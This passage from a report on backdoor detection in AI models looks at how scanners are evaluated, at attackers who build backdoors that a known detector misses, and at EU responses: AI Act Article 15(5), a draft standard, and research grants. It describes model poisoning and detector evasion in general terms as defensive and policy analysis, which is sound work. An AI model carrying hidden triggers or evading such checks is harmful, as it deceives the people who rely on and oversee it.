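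Smoothing is easier to apply. The defender adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this neutralises triggers much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger, or corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen one. A buyer who outsources only the computation can also supply the random numbers and require proof that the trainer used them. That would stop the attack on random Fourier features, but such proofs take much more computation than the training.

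### Attackers who know the detector

A backdoor doesn't have to be provably undetectable to get past the scanners people use. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found that detectors with high accuracy on standard benchmarks did much worse when the backdoor was trained more aggressively or more conservatively than usual. A benchmark whose backdoors were all trained with similar settings will therefore overstate the detection rate.

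Researchers in 2026 built backdoored models that several published detectors passed as clean, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports that other researchers demonstrated triggers that are not in the words of the input.

If a detector has been tested only on attacks that predate it, its detection rate may therefore fall soon after publication. In a more demanding test, a team receives the finished detector and tries to build backdoors that it misses. Khilar did this with his own method and defeated it in two ways. A buyer learns more from that result than from another success on the original models.

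### What a test report should state

*A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) calls for standard datasets, poisoning rates, baseline models and metrics, because results are otherwise hard to compare. Until these standards exist, each report has to describe its test in enough detail for readers to judge it. The table shows what such a description could include for Microsoft's scanner.

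| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Access | The model's files, including the weights; no training data or reference model |
| Trigger types covered | Fixed phrases at the start of the prompt |
| Planted behaviours covered | One fixed answer; insecure code |
| Backdoored models | 47 tested, 41 detected |
| Clean models | 13 tested, none flagged; the false positive rate could be as high as 21% |
| Threshold | A rise of more than 0.5 in the similarity of answers, or more than twice the rate of code weaknesses |
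| Known misses | Three models in which the trigger never appeared among the recurring strings; three small models in which pieces of the planted answer outranked it |

Details that look minor can decide whether a result applies. Reese and colleagues state that the triggers in one set of language models were random sentences of 5 to 20 words, while one of the searches reconstructed triggers of a fixed length of 10. They define the score as the share of harmless prompts on which the reconstructed trigger produces the reconstructed answer. A reader also needs to know the score at which the scanner raises an alarm.

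The report should identify the tested version by its hash and say whether anyone who knew the detector had tried to evade it. It should give the number of models behind each percentage so that readers can work out the uncertainty. The conclusion should be no broader than the search. For example, the examiner can defend "We found no fixed trigger phrase of up to ten tokens at the start of the prompt", but not "The model is clean".

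## Why European research policy took up the problem

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will soon require some companies to take measures against poisoned data and poisoned models, although no test can show that a model is clean. EU researchers were asking for standard ways to test AI before the Act existed, and the EU now pays for research on the problem.

### What EU researchers found missing

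In 2020, while the European Commission was preparing new rules on AI, its science service, the Joint Research Centre, published *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* (Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez, 2020). The report warned that attackers could use poisoned data to disable a system, make it less accurate or plant a backdoor. Training a complex model takes so much data and computing power that many organisations start from a model trained by someone else, which may already contain a backdoor.

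Their example of real harm, however, was an accident in 2018, when a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had switched between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle and as an unknown object, then settled on a bicycle 2.5 seconds before the impact. The designers had not accounted for people crossing the road where there is no crossing.

Hamon and colleagues found that no tools could yet guarantee that AI systems behave correctly. They suggested extending the EU's certification framework for digital products to AI. Certificates would be based on a risk assessment and extensive tests, including tests on outside data not used in training. A certificate might need an expiry date, because a system that keeps learning from new data can behave very differently after a few updates. They also asked for standard robustness tests and a catalogue of known weaknesses and remedies,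 since most machine-learning engineers come from statistics and know little about security procedures.

Tests on outside data can reveal many accidental faults, such as a medical classifier that works only on images from one hospital. But they would rarely reveal a backdoor, because that data seldom contains the trigger.

In December 2020 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a list of 74 threats to AI systems in *AI Cybersecurity Challenges*. One example is a surveillance camera whose classifier has learned to label a certain pattern "policeman". An attacker wearing a T-shirt with that pattern can carry a gun past the camera without setting off an alarm. Unlike much of the security literature, the list also covers accidents, such as staff corrupting a dataset by mistake or a system crash damaging a data index. Some threats appear in two categories because they can happen deliberately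 or by accident.

ENISA concluded that concrete security controls for these threats were still lacking. It called for research on automatic verification and new defences, and for a secure supply chain covering everything that goes into an AI system. It also noted that standards bodies had done little work on AI security.

Some of these gaps remained in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Research*, a brief for the agency (Ntalampiras, Misuraca and Rossel, 2023), called for standard datasets, a common framework for comparing the performance of tools, and methods to distinguish attacks from faults. It also noted that defences against adversarial attacks usually assume the defender knows the type of attack in advance.

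Ntalampiras and colleagues made five proposals for research grants, yet none was mainly about detecting corrupted models. They proposed test beds for AI security tools, AI programs that search computer systems for weaknesses, frameworks for assessing privacy, training for security staff, and a threat observatory. They classed three of the five as "AI for cybersecurity", which means using AI to protect other systems.

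The Joint Research Centre's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, also from 2023, offers principles for complying with the Act, which was then a proposal. It stresses that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole AI system, not only to the model inside it. A provider therefore can't rely on a clean scan of the weights, because the scan would miss a change to the system prompt like the one xAI reported for Grok.

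### What Article 15(5) requires

The AI Act's strictest duties for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive purposes such as border control. Under Article 15(5), as myctrl.tools' *Article 15.5* reproduces it, such systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that involve:

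- data poisoning, which the Act defines as manipulating the training data;
- model poisoning, which it defines as manipulating pre-trained components used in training;
- inputs designed to make the model fail, such as adversarial examples;
- attempts to extract confidential information;
- flaws in the model.

The terms have different meanings in different documents. In ENISA's 2020 list, "model poisoning" means replacing a model's file with a poisoned one. In the Act, it means corrupting a component before the provider builds on it. A hash check would catch the replaced file but may miss the corrupted component.

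The Act requires measures that suit the risks and circumstances, and the law firm Lewis Silkin sees an element of proportionality in this. A hospital that trained a small model on its own well-guarded records could argue that it needs few checks for poisoning. That argument would be harder to make for a company that fine-tuned a model from a public hub on web text.

Article 15(5) concerns attacks by third parties, so it doesn't obviously apply to a provider who plants a backdoor in its own product. Article 15(4) covers accidental corruption, requiring high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Since attacks and accidents can look alike, a provider would be wise to investigate them together.

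Responsibility lies with the provider, normally the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. A recital to the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) names data poisoning as a threat and says providers should take suitable measures, such as security controls, and also consider the underlying computer infrastructure. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess whether the system meets the requirements. The technical documentation must describe the system's cybersecurity measures and testing procedures.

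For poisoning, this file could include records of the data's sources, verified hashes and signatures, the results of data screening and trigger scans, and the provider's reasons for choosing these checks. But Article 15(5) doesn't specify a detection method, a minimum detection rate or a maximum false positive rate. A provider could therefore report that a scanner found nothing without showing that it can find the backdoors that matter.

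In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) noted that earlier work had paid little attention to these rules. They identified legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose AI models.

### The draft standard and the postponed dates

Harmonised standards are meant to supply the missing detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Once the EU has officially listed such a standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers.

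CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, is still a draft. It entered the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment on the text, on 7 May 2026, and its listed publication date is 12 January 2027. Its scope lists the same attacks as Article 15(5), and it is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure achieves a given aim. Such criteria could help an assessor judge a detector, but they are not a detection test. While the standard remains unpublished, no harmonised standard on AI cybersecurity prescribes such a test.

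Providers can already use other guidance, such as TS 104 223, a specification that the standards organisation ETSI published in April 2025. It sets baseline security requirements for developers, vendors and operators of AI. Help Net Security's *13 core principles to strengthen AI cybersecurity* (2025) reports that the specification covers risks such as data poisoning and hidden instructions in the text that a model reads. Following it may be good practice but doesn't bring the legal presumption that a harmonised standard would.

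The EU has also given providers more time. According to Digital Policy Alert, the rules for high-risk systems under Article 6(1), which covers AI in regulated products, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment moved that date to 2 August 2028 when it came into force in July 2026. The rules for sensitive uses such as border control now apply from 2 December 2027. If the standard appears on schedule, providers of systems for these sensitive uses will have less than 11 months to apply it before that date.

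### Two rounds of research grants

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, invites teams to apply for grants on set topics. Two of its cybersecurity topics deal directly with attacks on AI models.

| | Security of robust AI systems | SecureAI |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 29 June to 23 November 2023 | 3 March to 15 September 2026 |
| Budget | €12 million | €21.2 million |
| Expected projects | Two or three, at €4–6 million each | Four or five, at an average of €4.2–5.3 million |
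| Main aims | Security from the design stage; resilience to attack; use of context | Resistance to manipulation; detection of poisoning and backdoors; privacy |

The official reasons for the 2023 topic were concerns about the security and robustness of AI, including adversarial machine learning and data poisoning. *Security of robust AI systems*, a page in the EU's research project database CORDIS, adds that the work could lead to certification schemes. But according to EuroAccess's page of the same name, the expected results did not specifically include a method for detecting corrupted models.

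They did include "context awareness", meaning that a defence uses information about its surroundings. Ntalampiras and colleagues had listed the same gap in almost the same words. Their brief came out the month the topic opened, so it probably didn't inspire the topic. But they had done most of the work in 2021, and both texts may draw on the same earlier discussions.

In its SecureAI call, the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (2026) asks more specifically for methods to detect and mitigate data poisoning and backdoors. The Dutch government agency RVO explains in *Enhancing the Security, Privacy and Robustness of AI Models and Systems* that projects should improve the detection of manipulated training data. It mentions anomaly detection, tracing where data came from, and automatic validation.

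SecureAI has 77% more money than the 2023 topic, not adjusted for inflation, and the largest budget of the three topics in its call. Not all of the money will go to detection. Applicants need to contribute to only one of the listed outcomes, which also include privacy technology and models that resist adversarial inputs, so a project could win a grant without working on poisoned data. Horizon Europe applicants normally wait up to five months for a decision, so the winners may not be known until February 2027.

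### A funded project and a research network

The cPAID project won a grant in the 2023 round. A coordinator in Luxembourg leads 17 other participants from across Europe, including several small companies. CORDIS's *Cloud-based, platform-agnostic defence framework for AI applications* describes their plan to defend AI applications on different cloud platforms against both poisoning and adversarial inputs. They intend to combine methods such as adversarial training, explanations of a model's decisions, and information about current threats.

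The team also wants to test AI systems in realistic situations and write guidelines that could lead to certification. The project description includes no performance target, such as a detection rate at a given false positive rate. Without one, it will be hard to judge whether the finished tool detects poisoning well enough for a provider to rely on it.

ELSA, a research network the EU set up to work on secure and safe AI, concentrates on more basic questions. *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023) sets out the network's research agenda, which has three main parts: technical robustness and safety, private collaborative learning, and human oversight. The network plans to test its ideas on practical cases, including self-driving cars, health and cybersecurity.

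Poisoning is a particular problem in collaborative learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without sharing their data. One hospital in the group could send updates that plant a backdoor, and the others couldn't screen its records for poisoned examples. ELSA wants formal guarantees that this kind of training protects privacy and withstands manipulation.

The agenda also insists that researchers define the threat precisely before they claim that a system is robust. A guarantee against a hospital that sends poisoned updates, for example, doesn't cover a dishonest organiser who changes the finished weights. To avoid false promises, the agenda insists that researchers study what may be impossible, as in the proofs on undetectable backdoors in the previous section.

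### Stated reasons and likely reasons

The EU's legal plans are the best-documented reason for the research grants. The 2023 topic asked applicants to take account of the proposed AI Act and mentioned certification, and SecureAI calls for work that complies with the Act. A law that requires protection against poisoning creates a need for ways to check that protection. The concern itself came before the proposed Act. The reports of 2020 appeared before the Commission proposed it in 2021, although Hamon and colleagues wrote theirs to help prepare such rules.

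Published attacks better explain the early interest. Hamon and colleagues based their warnings largely on academic experiments, and the 2023 topic cites the risk of data poisoning. The 2025 study in which researchers planted backdoors with about 250 documents may have added to the pressure. It came out shortly before SecureAI opened, but the timing alone doesn't show that it influenced the call.

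Critical infrastructure is another stated concern, but the documents contain less evidence on it. Ntalampiras and colleagues discuss power grids, water networks and transport, and cite a newspaper's count of 126 Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine's power system by November 2022, but they don't claim that any of these attacks corrupted an AI system. ENISA's advisory group (2025) recommended monitoring how member states apply the AI Act, with a focus on critical sectors. The concern about infrastructure helps explain why officials consider a failure serious, but not why they expect poisoning in particular.

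The idea that reliance on foreign models and data motivated European research policy is partly an inference. ENISA warned in 2020 that AI supply chains cross borders and industries, and Hamon and colleagues warned about models from third parties. A European company that builds on an American or Chinese model faces this risk, but so does one that builds on a European supplier's model. Neither ENISA nor Hamon and colleagues singled out foreign models as more likely to be corrupted.

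Industrial policy is easier to document as a motive. ENISA described developing a secure European AI industry as a race and hoped that "AI made in Europe" would become a worldwide mark of quality. ELSA likewise called for sustained investment so that Europe could take the lead. Spending on AI security therefore also serves an economic aim, which would remain even if poisoning attacks turned out to be rare.

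### Would hidden tests help in Europe?

Horizon Europe mostly pays teams to develop tools and test them in their own projects. IARPA's TrojAI programme instead had separate institutions test detectors on hidden models, and a European programme could do the same.

Such tests would provide some of what EU researchers have requested since 2020. Everyone would use the same test data and measures, so a buyer could compare two detectors. The results would also be more trustworthy than developers' own figures. Those are often too optimistic, as BAIT's lower score on Microsoft's models suggests. Standards writers could see which detection rates are realistic before they decide what to expect of providers.

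A European programme could also test tools for detecting manipulated training data. SecureAI calls for better detection of this kind, whereas TrojAI concentrated on finished models. Testers could add poisoned documents and accidental labelling errors to a large text collection, then measure how well each tool finds both and how often it confuses them. That would address the gap between attacks and faults that Ntalampiras and colleagues identified.

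There are also good arguments against it. Test models are expensive to make, especially large language models, and TrojAI's problems with overfitting and uneven results between rounds could recur. The programme's final report is already public, so a European copy with the same kinds of backdoor would add little. Secret test sets are also hard to reconcile with ELSA's preference for open research, although the organisers could release each set after its round.

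A more serious danger is that regulators might treat a good score as proof of safety. Hamon and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people target it. If the law accepted any scanner that detected 90% of the test backdoors, developers would optimise their scanners for those backdoors, and attackers would use others.

On balance, the case for hidden tests is strong as long as they remain a source of evidence rather than a pass mark. The organisers would need to add new kinds of corruption in every round, let an independent team try to evade each detector, and publish false positive rates along with detection rates.
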